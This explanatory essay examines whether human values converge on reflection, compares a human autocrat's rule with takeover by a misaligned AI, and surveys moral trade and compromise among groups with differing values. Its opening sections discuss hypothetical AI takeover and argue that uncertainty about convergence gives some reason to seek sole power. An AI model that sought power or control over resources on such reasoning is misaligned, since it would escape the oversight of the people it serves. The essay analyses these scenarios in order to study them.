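# Moral Trade and Compromise When Human Reflection Does Not Converge

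## Why would lasting disagreement make every sole ruler about equally bad?

Advanced AI could let one human or one AI system take lasting control of nearly all the resources that civilisation will ever have. People who study this prospect tend to see rule by a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, as an almost total loss, and rule by a human autocrat as bad but less so, since the autocrat at least has human values. That ranking depends on how far people would agree if they thought matters through, which philosophers dispute. If people would go on disagreeing, the autocrat starts to look much more like the AI, and it becomes worth asking whether a future in which many people hold power and bargain across their moral differences would be better than either.

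In one possible world, the sole ruler is a stranger, someone from anywhere on Earth whose AI systems do whatever he asks and whom nobody can remove. In another, a misaligned AI rules just as securely. Each ruler has time to work out what it wants, then uses every reachable galaxy for that purpose. One person, the evaluator, scores both worlds by her own values. If human disagreement runs deep enough, the argument goes, she should give both worlds nearly the same low score.

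A person's reflective values are what they would want after long, well-informed thought of a kind they endorse. Convergence means that different people's reflective values end up nearly the same. Much of the writing on the subject instead uses the term "correct" moral view, which seems to presuppose moral facts. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) suggests that readers who doubt there are moral facts can take "the correct view" to mean the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection.

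The evaluator scores futures on a scale where 0 is an empty future, 1 is the best achievable one, and a world worse than nothing is negative. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, defines this scale precisely. The best future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Any other future F has the score v(F) = p if the evaluator thinks that F for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best future and 1 − p of extinction. If she thinks the stranger's world is as good as a gamble with a 3 per cent chance of the best future, it scores 0.03. The score measures a share of the value that was possible, so even a rich and peaceful world can score 0.03. Two rulers are "equally bad" in the sense that both lose nearly all of that value, though daily life under them could be very different.

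### A narrow target

The argument starts from Forethought's claim that, on most plausible moral views, very few futures would be "mostly great", meaning that they score above 0.5, unless somebody deliberately aimed at them. Forethought's essay describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on an Earth where nature has recovered, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one. Such a world might still wrongly treat digital minds as property. It might pursue bliss when achievement and friendship were what mattered, or the other way round. It might stay in one solar system when billions of galaxies were within reach. The inhabitants might not notice these failings, since they have most of what they want for themselves.

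Flaws like these do great damage if the parts of value multiply. In a toy model from the same essay, the value of a future is the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5 whatever N is, but the expected product is 2^−N, or about 0.03 with five factors. A five-factor future at the 75th percentile has a value of only 0.034, while one at the 99.9th has a value of 0.48. One very low factor can make a future's value low even if all the others are high. For example, the factors 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021. The model is only an illustration, and nobody has shown that real value has five factors or that they multiply.

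Scale has the same effect for anyone with linear values, who considers twice the resources twice as valuable, without limit. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so by these values an ideal society that kept to the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what is possible. Filling the other galaxies would not be enough either. Forethought argues that the value of different uses of the same resources is probably fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses are worth far more than nearly all the rest. If so, a ruler would have to find almost exactly the right use and repeat it everywhere. The direct evidence for this is thin. The essay cites a preliminary survey in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the runner-up. That is suggestive about human experience, but it is weak evidence about the minds that a future civilisation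 might build.

Forethought thinks that most views on which value has a ceiling are also hard to satisfy. If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, humanity's contribution is so small a part of the total that value is in practice still linear. If it applies only to the difference humanity makes, but the view counts goods and bads separately, then a future that is bad in as little as one part in 10^22 can have less than half the value of the best future. Only views that have a low ceiling and subtract bads from goods before applying it are easy to satisfy, and Forethought finds those hard to defend. Forethought also admits an awkward consequence: someone who accepts that the target is narrow should hope for a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction over the certainty of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. An evaluator who would sincerely hope for the certain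 future is scoring it above 0.6, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future is 1, and the rest of the argument has much less force for her.

### From a slightly wrong AI to a slightly different human

A narrow target matters much more if near misses are worth far less than hits. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that they are. He wrote that a future that fails to inherit human values in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". He imagined three minds that each lack a single thing, and he thinks the future loses its worth in each case. The first has nearly everything people care about except their dislike of repetition, so it replays one perfect experience until the end of time. The second has all the right feelings but doesn't care whether they are true, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither.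 The third makes real discoveries, but nobody conscious is there to enjoy them.

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for the general reasoning behind such examples, and the closest he finds is an idea called extremal Goodhart. Suppose two sets of values mostly agree about the options people ordinarily face. An agent of modest power chooses among those options, so its best choice by one set will usually be decent by the other. A vastly powerful agent searches a far larger space, including arrangements of matter no one has ever considered, where the two sets may no longer agree. The best option by the first set may then be no better by the second than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth about nothing. Carlsmith grants that the argument isn't airtight and that someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He also relays the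 researcher Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples involve rather specific ways of being "slightly different". The examples remove a whole ingredient, whereas two humans might only mix the same ingredients in different proportions.

Yudkowsky was worried about AI, but his reasoning applies to any two agents whose values differ, and Carlsmith applies it to humans. Some of Carlsmith's friends endorse futures of endlessly repeated bliss, or of people in experience machines. If they would still endorse them on reflection, they are in effect paperclippers by Yudkowsky's values, after the stock example of a misaligned AI that turns all matter into paperclips. Utilitarians can also disagree this much with each other. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. The two groups share styles of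 thinking and even blogging communities, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would empty it.

The usual account of how an AI's goals go astray also applies to humans. Evidence eventually challenges wrong beliefs, but nothing in the world corrects values that are merely different. A mind that starts with half-consistent drives can therefore settle on any of many sets of values as it resolves the inconsistencies, depending on where it started. Human minds also start with half-consistent drives, and their starting points differ, though less than those of humans and AIs do. Many human wants are also plainly partial, as when Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally.

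This argument ultimately implies that nobody is fit to rule except the evaluator, and not even the evaluator a year from now, who will have read another book and changed a little. Carlsmith describes this position to show where certain assumptions lead, but he does not adopt it. He calls the assumptions questionable, thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips, and warns against dwelling on what each person would do as an all-powerful optimiser. He does, however, put the burden of proof on optimists about human rulers, who often claim that people would converge if they reflected. He calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

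The argument uses two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that people's values still differ after reflection, and the second is that value is fragile, meaning that strong optimisation turns small differences in values into large losses. Fragility would do no harm between people who ended up with identical values, and differences in values would do little harm if value were not fragile.

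### Why agreement on health and wealth may not last

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the companion essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives several reasons to discount the obvious evidence for convergence, which is that people already agree on so much. Nearly everyone favours health, wealth and autonomy, and many disagreements, such as the one over euthanasia, can depend more on predicted consequences than on basic values.

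Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure makes a life go well, wants hospitals. So does someone who thinks that a life goes well when the person's preferences are satisfied, though neither values health for its own sake. Once everybody is healthy and rich, they have to decide what to use their health and wealth for. The hedonist's ideal life might become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, and on the preference view, a life might even get worse as it came closer to that ideal.

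People also have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US federal government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. We can infer little from such agreement about what people would think without the pressure.

People have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could be close now and still diverge later. Two walkers who leave the same spot are close together after ten metres, whichever way each goes, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in heading will have put them far apart. Technology would let people's views move further from where they started, since some people might enhance themselves, copy their minds into computers and then rewrite them, or rely on AI advisers with very different outlooks. The analogy assumes, though,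 that nothing draws the walkers together. If reflection leads people toward the same moral conclusions, more of it would bring them closer, so the dispute is about whether ethics has such a common endpoint.

Forethought argues that reflection probably does not converge if there are no moral facts independent of what people think. Moral views have "free parameters", settings that they leave open and that someone must fix before acting on them. Even two people who both become classical utilitarians after long reflection could fix these differently. If one of them controlled the universe, he would have to decide what exactly happiness is, which sizes and types of brain or computer produce the most of it from a given stock of resources, and which experiences to run on them. The options include experiences that no one has ever had, and some that no human could have while remaining the same person.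 Without moral facts to settle which experiences are best, each utilitarian has only his own dispositions to go on, and the preferences humans share are too coarse to lead both to the same choice among so many options. The essay compares this to two people choosing the same needle from an astronomical haystack. Carlsmith raises the same worry about "hedonium-1" and "hedonium-2", two slightly different conceptions of optimal pleasure. He asks whether their supporters would see each other as "paperclippers", agents who fill the universe with something worthless.

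Utilitarians have fewer questions to settle than people with other moral views, who must also decide which things besides welfare count, how to trade them off, and the exact mathematical form of any diminishing returns. People can also differ in how they reflect, for example in how much weight they give first intuitions against simplicity, which arguments they find persuasive, and how far they are willing to move from their starting point.

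All this makes it likely that the two utilitarians would choose differently, but it does not show how much either would lose by the other's choice. Suppose the second utilitarian finds the first one's favourite experience 80 per cent as good as her own for the same resources. His universe is then worth 0.8 to her, on a scale where her own is worth 1, and she loses little. If she finds his favourite a thousandth as good, his universe is worth 0.001 to her. The result depends on how steeply value falls as experiences differ from each person's favourite. The only support for a steep fall is the fat-tailed distribution, which is the least tested part of the case.

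### Three ways reflection could turn out

Forethought distinguishes three possibilities, and the stranger and the AI compare differently under each.

Beings who start with different preferences, whether humans, aliens or AIs, may hardly converge at all, even after reflection. If so, a stranger who ruled alone would optimise the world for his favourite thing, an AI would optimise it for its own, and someone judging by different preferences would score both worlds near 0. The claim that every sole ruler is about equally bad depends on this lack of convergence, and also on value being fragile, meaning that a world optimised for slightly wrong values loses almost all its value.

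Humans may instead converge with one another while AIs and aliens reach different conclusions. The stranger's world could then score close to 1 if he reflects and acts on the result, while the AI's would stay near 0. The usual ranking is based on this assumption. Convergence might also be limited to smaller groups, such as the followers of one religion, and the stranger's score would then depend on which group he belongs to.

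Convergence may instead be broad, so that a fair share of humans, aliens and AIs would all arrive at the same views. An AI that reflected well might then rule as well as the stranger, and both worlds could score high. Both could also score low, because a ruler may refuse to reflect, or may learn what is good and not care. The two worlds might again score about the same, but that score would not have to be low.

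Forethought finds it less plausible than the alternatives that only humans would converge, though many people hold this view. If shared preferences cannot bring two utilitarians to the same experience, they can hardly bring all of humanity to one narrow target. Convergence on such a target would have to come from something in the world itself, such as arguments that are much stronger for one moral view, or experiences whose goodness anyone who has them tends to recognise. AIs could find these too. This reasoning is good as long as the target is very narrow. If an evaluator would accept a wider range of futures, common genes, bodies and upbringing might bring most humans within that range and leave most AIs outside it.

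An AI might also come close to human values more directly. A Forethought newsletter argues that, if there is no objective value, philosophically reflective AIs would produce an upgraded version of human values. But this presumably holds only for AIs that start with human values, and a misaligned AI, more or less by definition, doesn't.

Even with no convergence, a human ruler and an AI ruler need not be exactly equally bad. Tom Davidson's *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025) compares them by character and training. Humans often benefit from immoral behaviour as they learn, whereas developers can craft an AI's training data to avoid rewarding such behaviour and can monitor what the AI does. But an AI takeover would suggest that those methods had failed, and Davidson allows that an AI might have values so alien that it did nothing of value, which he thinks is less likely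 for a human. For an evaluator with linear values, such differences may be tiny when both outcomes are above 0. They could matter more below 0, since a cruel ruler can make a world worse than an empty one.

The three possibilities also affect what one person should do. Forethought concedes that someone certain that there would be no convergence would have an argument for seeking power, since no one else would produce what she values. In its example, someone with a billionth of all power multiplies it a hundredfold over a lifetime, which raises the future's value from a hundred-millionth to a millionth of what it would be under her sole rule. If convergence is broad, Forethought thinks she could do more good by making survival more likely or by improving the future that follows. It concludes that she should act much more on the assumption that convergence is broad, though this is not evidence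 that it will happen.

### Wants that include other people

Part of what humans want is for other humans to get what they want. Parents often hope their children will have the lives the children would choose, and many people feel this more weakly towards strangers. If the ruling stranger still felt it after reflection, then optimising hard for his values would also serve the evaluator's, however odd hers were. Extremal Goodhart would be less of a problem because he would consult her values directly instead of working from a slightly wrong copy of them. This is probably the best reason to expect a human ruler to be better than an AI even if human values never converge. Its strength depends on whether the concern survives reflection and absolute power, and on how large a part of his values it makes up.

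People can also do well without being in charge. Suppose everyone wants plenty of good food and doesn't care whether anyone else starves. Any one of them would be a disaster for the rest as sole ruler, yet they could all support a machine that feeds everybody. Their wants have nothing in common except that each takes few resources to satisfy. Wants that grow without limit are much harder to accommodate in such an arrangement.

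In a comment published with Carlsmith's essay, a reader argues that if every powerful newcomer with different values made things worse for the people already here, ordinary population growth would be bad for them. He doubts that he would be better off on an Earth of 800 million people than on one of 8 billion, even though he would hold a larger share of the power.

People already live among billions of others whose ideal universes they might detest, and it seldom matters, because none of those others can impose one. Carlsmith observes that much of what makes the stranger frightening is the assumption that he becomes dictator of everything and then optimises without restraint. On this view, the problem is less anyone's values than the balance of power. Carlsmith adds that having many rulers does not solve the problem by itself. AIs that want staples, thumbtacks and paperclips might trade contentedly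 over a universe that holds nothing the evaluator cares about, so someone who shares her values must have enough power to protect them. The stranger and the AI get the same low score only if one side takes everything. If the evaluator's side keeps even a small share, her score also depends on what that share can obtain from people who want different things. One way to obtain more is moral trade, in which differing moral views make possible an exchange that each party thinks improves the world.

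## What is moral trade, and where do its gains come from?

Two children who each prefer the other's packed lunch can both gain by swapping. Ord (2015) argues in *Moral Trade* that moral trade works the same way, but with differences in moral views instead of taste. Each party usually ends up thinking that the world is better or that they have done more of what they ought to do.

In Ord's first example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants farmed animals to suffer less. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to help people in poor countries, but he eats meat most days because it is a bit more convenient, and he doesn't think animals matter morally. Victoria has been giving about $100 a year to fight poverty. They agree that she will give 1 per cent of her income instead, for as long as he eats no meat. Either can end the deal at any time.

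Paul and Victoria have not changed each other's minds. Paul still thinks that animals don't matter, but by giving up meat he gets several hundred extra dollars a year to the poor, which he finds well worth the inconvenience. Victoria cares much less about poverty than about animals and would not have given 1 per cent for the poor alone, but her donation also secures Paul's change of diet, which roughly doubles what she does for animals. Both gain because each can do, with little sacrifice, something the other values highly. Suppose Paul would give up meat for anything over $100 a year in extra donations, and Victoria would give up to $600. Any sum in between leaves both better off by their own values, and the exact figure depends on how they bargain.

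Even direct opponents can trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity fighting a gun control bill, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one supporting it. If the charities are equally effective, the donations cancel out. Both also think well of Oxfam, so they agree to send it the whole $2,000 instead. Rebecca would prefer to spend her $1,000 fighting the bill only if Christopher's $1,000 would not go to supporting it.

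The two planned donations don't have to be equal. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could redirect $1,000 each and he would still give $9,000 to gun control. The deal can also work if both are somewhat overconfident. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. To Rebecca, the two opposed $1,000 donations together are then worth the same as $500 to her side. She gives that up for $2,000 to Oxfam, so she gains if a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as it does with her campaigners.

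A deal is possible only if some available option is better, by both parties' values, than the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Sometimes no such option exists at first, and the parties have to create one. Ord imagines two people who could achieve more by working together for an afternoon, though each cares mainly about their own project. Suppose each scores an afternoon of working separately at 10, and working together on one person's project scores 16 for that person and 8 for the other. The person whose project wasn't chosen would refuse, but if they toss a coin to choose the project, each has an expected score of 12. They could also both work on his project in exchange for him moving some of his charitable giving to a cause of hers.

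### Compromise in place of a fight

Victoria and Paul lose nothing if their talks fail, since they go on as before. Parties competing for power may have much more to lose. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a race between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems despite the suffering in them, and animal welfarists, who want to end that suffering even if most wild habitats have to go. Whichever side first controls an artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a human's, will impose its values on everything within reach. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so with even odds, the fight has an expected value of 50 for each.

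The two sides could compromise instead. The welfarists would remove 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and add lifelike robots and simulated wildlife that doesn't suffer. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this outcome at 60 and be certain to get it.

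The figure of 60 is an illustration, but the reasoning is general. If one side lost a point for every point the other gained, a settlement between equals would give each 50, the same as the fight. The settlement does better because each side cares about some things more than others and can give up what matters least to it. Tomasik draws one possible trade-off as y = 100 − x²/100, where x and y are the two sides' scores. On that curve, an equal settlement gives each side about 62.

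Compromise also removes risk, and how much that is worth depends on a party's values. Tomasik imagines an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself. Alone, she has almost no chance of winning control of the universe, but a compromise could give her nearly everything she wants while taking very little from the others. Agents with linear values gain nothing from certainty itself. If one AI wants only paperclips, another wants only staples, and the paperclip AI has twice the power, the paperclip AI is indifferent between two-thirds of all resources and a two-thirds chance of getting everything. Some agents would prefer to fight. If an agent thinks that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much to it as the whole, so an even chance of the whole is twice as good. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

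### What a very advanced society could still trade

Some of today's reasons for trade would fade. People often buy and sell shares because they disagree about the future, and superintelligent advisers might leave them less to disagree about. Forethought lists several differences that would probably remain. Some groups might want star systems with rocky, habitable planets, while others want to preserve the most beautiful regions of space. Some might care most about our own solar system, while others might value a distant galaxy just as much. A group that wants to benefit people now alive would want resources soon, and a more patient group could wait in return for more. Groups could also differ in their attitudes to risk. Even a very advanced society might not know whether aliens had already settled a faraway galaxy, and a group that minds that risk less could accept the galaxy and give up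 a safer one in exchange.

Differences like these create gains even between agents with linear values. In another of Tomasik's examples, an AI that makes paperclips needs planets, for their iron and carbon, while a group that wants to run happy simulated minds needs stars, for their energy. If each gives the other what it has less use for, both end up with more of what they want than if each had taken an equal mixture.

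The parties may also gain from a hybrid good, which is a single use of resources that scores highly on two or more moral views. In Forethought's example, one group is hedonists, who want bliss, and the other cares mainly about wisdom. If they divide the available galaxies equally, each group gets half of what it could have had. They could instead fill all the galaxies with beings who are both very blissful and very wise. If each group thought this 90 per cent as good as its own ideal, each would get 90 per cent of what it could have had instead of half. Between two equal parties, any hybrid that both rate at more than half of their ideal is better than dividing the resources.

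Nobody knows whether such beings are possible without giving up much of the bliss or the wisdom. If the hedonists place much value on only a few very particular experiences, wise beings may be unable to have those experiences, and the hedonists could then value the hybrid less than their own half.

Sometimes only one side can make the hybrid. Tomasik imagines a staple that can hold paperclips inside it, while no paperclip can hold a staple. The staple-making AI can then offer to add paperclips to its staples in return for a larger share of the resources than its power alone would have secured.

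Parties with similar values can have less to gain from trading with each other than with someone whose values are quite different. Suppose Annie and Bob both care most about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Forethought argues that Annie or Bob could probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with each other, since no act of worship honours both gods. Two groups of utilitarians with slightly different ideas of the best experience could be in the same position as Annie and Bob.

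### Whether the other side will perform, and whether it would have anyway

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust, which he divides into two problems. One is factual trust, or confidence that the other side will keep its promise. The political scientist Pelc's 2025 draft paper, *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, uses a simple model to show why this is difficult. A Democrat and a Republican each plan to give $100 to their own party. Each values a dollar to their own party at γ, a dollar to the other party at −γ, and a dollar to a shared charity at α. If both give to their parties, each scores 0, and if both give to the charity, each scores 200α. However, someone who breaks the deal while the other keeps it scores 100γ + 100α, which is more than 200α whenever γ is greater than α. Stronger partisan convictions (a higher γ) therefore make cheating more tempting without changing the value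 of an honest deal.

Ord suggests the usual remedies. Victoria can show Paul her donation receipts each year, and either can stop if the other does. Each could also deposit money that they would forfeit by breaking the deal.

Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other party would not have done the same thing without the deal. Paul might have been about to give up meat anyway, in which case Victoria gets nothing for her side of the deal. Even Paul may not know whether he would have. Shoppers rarely have this worry, because a greengrocer would not have given them the vegetables for free. Ord thinks that contract law can't help here and that longer deals make the problem worse. He expects the problem to be smallest in short deals between friends, or between people known for their honesty.

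In *Counterfactual Trust*, the blogger jefftk (2014) points out how close moral trade comes to extortion. A neighbour offers, for a fee, not to build a second storey that would block your view of the sea. If he really wants the extra storey, but less than you want the view, the payment makes both of you better off. If he only thought of it to get the payment, you have paid him not to do something he was never going to do. Similarly, if many people were being paid to promise not to eat meat, some might keep eating it only so that they could sell that promise. Ord answers that people would stop making such offers if they came to think the offers did more harm than good. That may be too hopeful, because each deal can look worthwhile to its buyer even if many such deals together encourage the behaviour they are meant to stop.

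### Views that forbid some exchanges

Moral trade suits consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, because most of them do not care who produces a good result. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they would do, so they will refuse any trade that requires them to act in such a way, though none of Ord's examples does. A deontologist may also think that a good deed done only as part of a bargain has little moral worth. Ord replies that the poor still get help, and that societies already give people selfish reasons to behave well, such as the threat of prison. He thinks even virtue ethicists, who care most about character, have some reason to trade. Aristotle held that people become just by doing just things, and someone who avoids meat as part of a deal might grow more compassionate.

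Strict principles can make someone a better trading partner. A person who believes that breaking promises is always wrong will keep a deal even when nobody is watching. Most forms of consequentialism imply that people should break a deal if doing so would do more good and they would never face any consequences for it.

Tomasik notes that offering money to people who hold certain values sacred can make them less willing to compromise. They are more likely to compromise on one sacred value in return for gains on another, so a market in moral trades may need more than a single currency.

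Two parties can also make a trade that each thinks improves the world but that a third finds appalling. Ord expects this to matter little if people of all views take part, because many trades will also please outsiders. A person with unusual values and little power has less reason to be reassured, because the trades others make may not serve her values at all.

### Would people agree?

Pelc argues that moral preferences differ from tastes because people want others to share them. Someone who loves blueberries is better off if other people prefer raspberries, because there is less competition for blueberries and more chance to swap. A vegetarian gets no such benefit from other people's taste for meat. Even if she could make every possible moral trade, she would rather they all agreed with her, so on this account moral trade is always second best to agreement.

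Pelc uses this difference to define moral trade more narrowly than Ord does. Suppose a Jewish and a Christian employee swap shifts so that each can keep their holy days. Pelc calls this ordinary trade, because neither minds what the other does. Ord would probably count it as moral trade, since he includes cases where two people have different duties because of who they are.

According to Pelc, moral trade would work best if everyone cared intensely about a different issue and not at all about anyone else's. Each person could then agree to behave as all the others wished, and without transaction costs they would do as well as a population in complete moral agreement. But this works only if one person can satisfy everyone at once, for example by eating no meat and using only open-source software. Groups that want the same galaxies for different purposes cannot do that unless they find a hybrid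 good. Political polarisation also makes trade harder because it merges separate issues into one dispute and leaves opponents with fewer causes in common.

In 2024, Pelc ran two survey experiments to find out whether Americans would accept such deals. In the first, 2,244 people imagined that they had $100 for a political cause and that someone else had $100 for the opposing one. They could agree to send both sums instead to a charity they had picked, such as a children's hospital. Agreement was 86.2 per cent when the causes were the Democratic and Republican parties and 73 per cent when they were pro-choice and pro-life organisations. Some participants first read that members of Congress trade votes. Pelc expected them to be more willing to agree, but they were less willing.

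The second experiment involved 2,139 Democrats and Republicans in the last days of the presidential campaign, and the money would go to public parks. Even so close to the election, 83 per cent agreed. Strong partisans were less willing than moderates (78 per cent against 88), but it made almost no difference whether Pelc described the opponent as moderate or strongly committed.

Pelc also asked participants in the first experiment for their main reservation. Among those offered the party deal, 27 per cent chose distrust of Taylor, 14 per cent said that people should not make deals over political or moral beliefs, and 4 per cent said they would be betraying their own beliefs. He concludes that practical worries matter more than principled ones. This is less clear for abortion, where 23 per cent chose distrust and 29 per cent chose one of the two principled objections.

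These results show that most people don't find the idea repugnant, but are weak evidence of what people would do. Nobody gave up any money, and it is easy to choose a children's hospital over a political party in a survey. Pelc also tested whether a completed trade made people more tolerant of the other party, and found no statistically significant effect. However, the abstract of a later version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, suggests that trading may reduce polarisation by fostering tolerance.

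Pelc's deals also never required anyone to help the other side. Fridman and Gershon (2023), in *Reply to Kasper et al*, asked people to choose between taking $1 from a donation to an organisation on their own side and adding $1 to a donation to an opposing one. About two-thirds took the dollar from their own side. The researchers argue that supporting the opposing organisation threatens people's identity as members of their group. If so, people may readily stop opposing each other but be much slower to trade favours, as when a supporter of gun rights funds gun control in return for help with something else.

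### Obstacles that advanced AI might remove

Distrust was the most common reservation that Pelc's participants chose, and it may be the easiest for advanced AI to deal with. Forethought suggests that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible, so parties would not need to trust each other to carry them out. Trading would take very few resources compared with the gains, and each party could have huge numbers of AI delegates searching for deals that nobody would otherwise notice.

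Cost and legal uncertainty have hindered real attempts at moral trade. In 2012 a website called Repledge was meant to match donations to the Democrats against donations to the Republicans and send the money to charity, but it closed before anyone could trade. Ord presumes it closed because of unresolved legal questions. Pelc reports that regulators eventually approved the scheme, but that its founder, who estimated the cost at about $2 million, lacked the money.

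Other obstacles look harder to remove. A contract that specifies what Paul will eat can't establish what he would have eaten without it. An AI that could predict him very accurately might be able to establish this, if he let it, but that assumes more than good contracts. Better contracts also wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks it is wrong to bargain over moral beliefs at all.

Distance would also limit trade, however intelligent the traders were. Tomasik considers a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Sending representatives and hearing back would take the most distant members 110 million years at the speed of light. Checking that the inhabitants of a faraway galaxy had kept their word would be even harder, since they could destroy the inspectors. He therefore thinks a bargain would be easiest to strike before the first probes leave,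 either by dividing up the universe or by agreeing on one compromise design to spread everywhere. Both plans would work only if the settlers kept the same goals for billions of years, which Tomasik doubts anyone could easily guarantee.

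## How much can bargaining recover for different kinds of values?

If people struck a bargain before the first probes left, they would be trading claims to galaxies that nobody had reached yet. How much a person could gain from this depends mainly on how much she values additional resources. If one galaxy gives her nearly everything she wants, she loses almost nothing by giving up her other claims. But if her values are linear in resources, the last galaxy matters as much to her as the first. We assume for now that everyone keeps their agreements and that nobody uses threats to extort concessions.

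### When one side is easily satisfied

Suppose two groups have equal claims to 1,000 galaxies, and each scores outcomes on a scale where 1 is its best possible future. The homesteaders have satiable values, meaning that a small share of all resources can almost fully satisfy them. A single galaxy gives them a score of 0.99. The expanders have linear values, so every galaxy adds 0.001 to their score. If each group uses its own 500 galaxies, the homesteaders score almost 1 and the expanders 0.5. If the homesteaders keep one galaxy and the expanders take the other 999, the scores are 0.99 and 0.999. The homesteaders lose about 0.01 and the expanders gain 0.499, so the expanders can offer a lot in return and still be better off.

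Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom do a similar calculation in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They consider "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that could get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. Suppose these minds received 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans received 0.01 per cent. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of wellbeing, would find this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. From an ordinary human perspective, it might be over 90 per cent as good as humans keeping everything, because the economy would be so much larger than today's. Shulman and Bostrom think such an arrangement is easy to describe but much harder to keep stable once the digital minds greatly outnumber humans.

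A thousand groups of homesteaders could each keep one galaxy and together use only a 20-millionth of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. An evaluator from one of these groups would score the future at about 0.99 as long as her group kept its galaxy, even if it controlled nothing else.

The expanders are in a harder position if they start out weak. Suppose the homesteaders own 999 of the 1,000 galaxies and the expanders own one, so the expanders score 0.001. Forethought compares this kind of minority to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because few of the owners care about the coins as much as he does. But the coins' owners still want money, whereas the homesteaders already have nearly everything they want. The homesteaders would lose only 0.01 by handing over 998 galaxies,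 but the expanders would struggle to offer them anything worth more than that in return. If the homesteaders were completely satisfied, no offer could make them better off.

The expanders can reduce the homesteaders' loss by asking for slightly less. Suppose a second galaxy would remove 99 per cent of whatever the homesteaders still lacked after the first. If they keep two, they score 0.9999 and lose only a hundredth as much as if they kept one, while the expanders still get 0.998. The expanders can also take on some of the homesteaders' risk. If there is a 10 per cent chance that aliens already occupy the homesteaders' only galaxy, its expected value to them falls from 0.99 to 0.891. The expanders could promise to replace it if it turns out to be occupied. The homesteaders already had this protection when they owned 999 galaxies, but the promise means they lose much less by giving most of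 them up.

The expanders have to offer the homesteaders something other than distant galaxies. They might own land in the homesteaders' home galaxy, or have resources to offer now, before anyone can travel far. They could also promise not to build anything in their new galaxies that the homesteaders would detest. But if the homesteaders want the other galaxies left untouched, they are not satiable, and the expanders can no longer get those galaxies by giving up little.

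Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) predicts that people like the homesteaders would trade away most of their resources. They would prefer safe resources near Earth to a larger quantity far away that might already have occupants, and people with linear values would happily take the larger quantity in exchange. This seems plausible for people who would still benefit from more safety, but it applies less to people so rich that they are already safe.

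### When everyone has linear values

Suppose there are N groups with equal shares and linear values, and each sees no value in the others' favourite uses of resources. If each group uses its share on its own favourite, each scores 1/N. If they instead devote everything to a hybrid good that each group considers h times as good as its own favourite, each scores h. The hybrid is better only if h is greater than 1/N, and it multiplies every group's score by h × N. Since h cannot be more than 1, no group can gain more than N-fold.

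| Groups (N) | Worth of the hybrid to each (h) | Score if they divide the resources | Score if they all make the hybrid | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 90 |

A group can gain many times over from trade simply because it started with very little. Two groups would reject a hybrid worth 0.05 to each, since it is ten times worse than dividing the galaxies. A hundred groups would welcome the same hybrid because it makes each of them five times better off. But the recovered share, the part of the best achievable value that an evaluator gets from a plural future, is still only 0.05, so she has lost 95 per cent of what was possible. Two groups with a hybrid worth 0.9 gain only 1.8-fold from trade, but they end up with a far better future by both their values.

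Forethought uses this limit to argue that people with linear values would gain little from hybrids. Even if two partners could each get 99.999 per cent of what they wanted from both their galaxies, they would only double their scores. A hundredfold gain would require a hybrid that was nearly ideal for a hundred value systems at once, and Forethought doubts that one usually exists. It is more optimistic about a different kind of trade, where people pool resources for something they all value a little.

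The hundred groups can split into smaller coalitions that each make their own hybrid. If k groups pool their shares to make a hybrid worth h to each of them, each group scores k × h / 100. Ten groups with a hybrid worth 0.6 would each score 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 they would get from the hybrid that suits all hundred. Two groups with a hybrid worth 0.9 would each score only 0.018. The best coalition size therefore depends on how quickly the hybrid's value to each member falls as more groups join.

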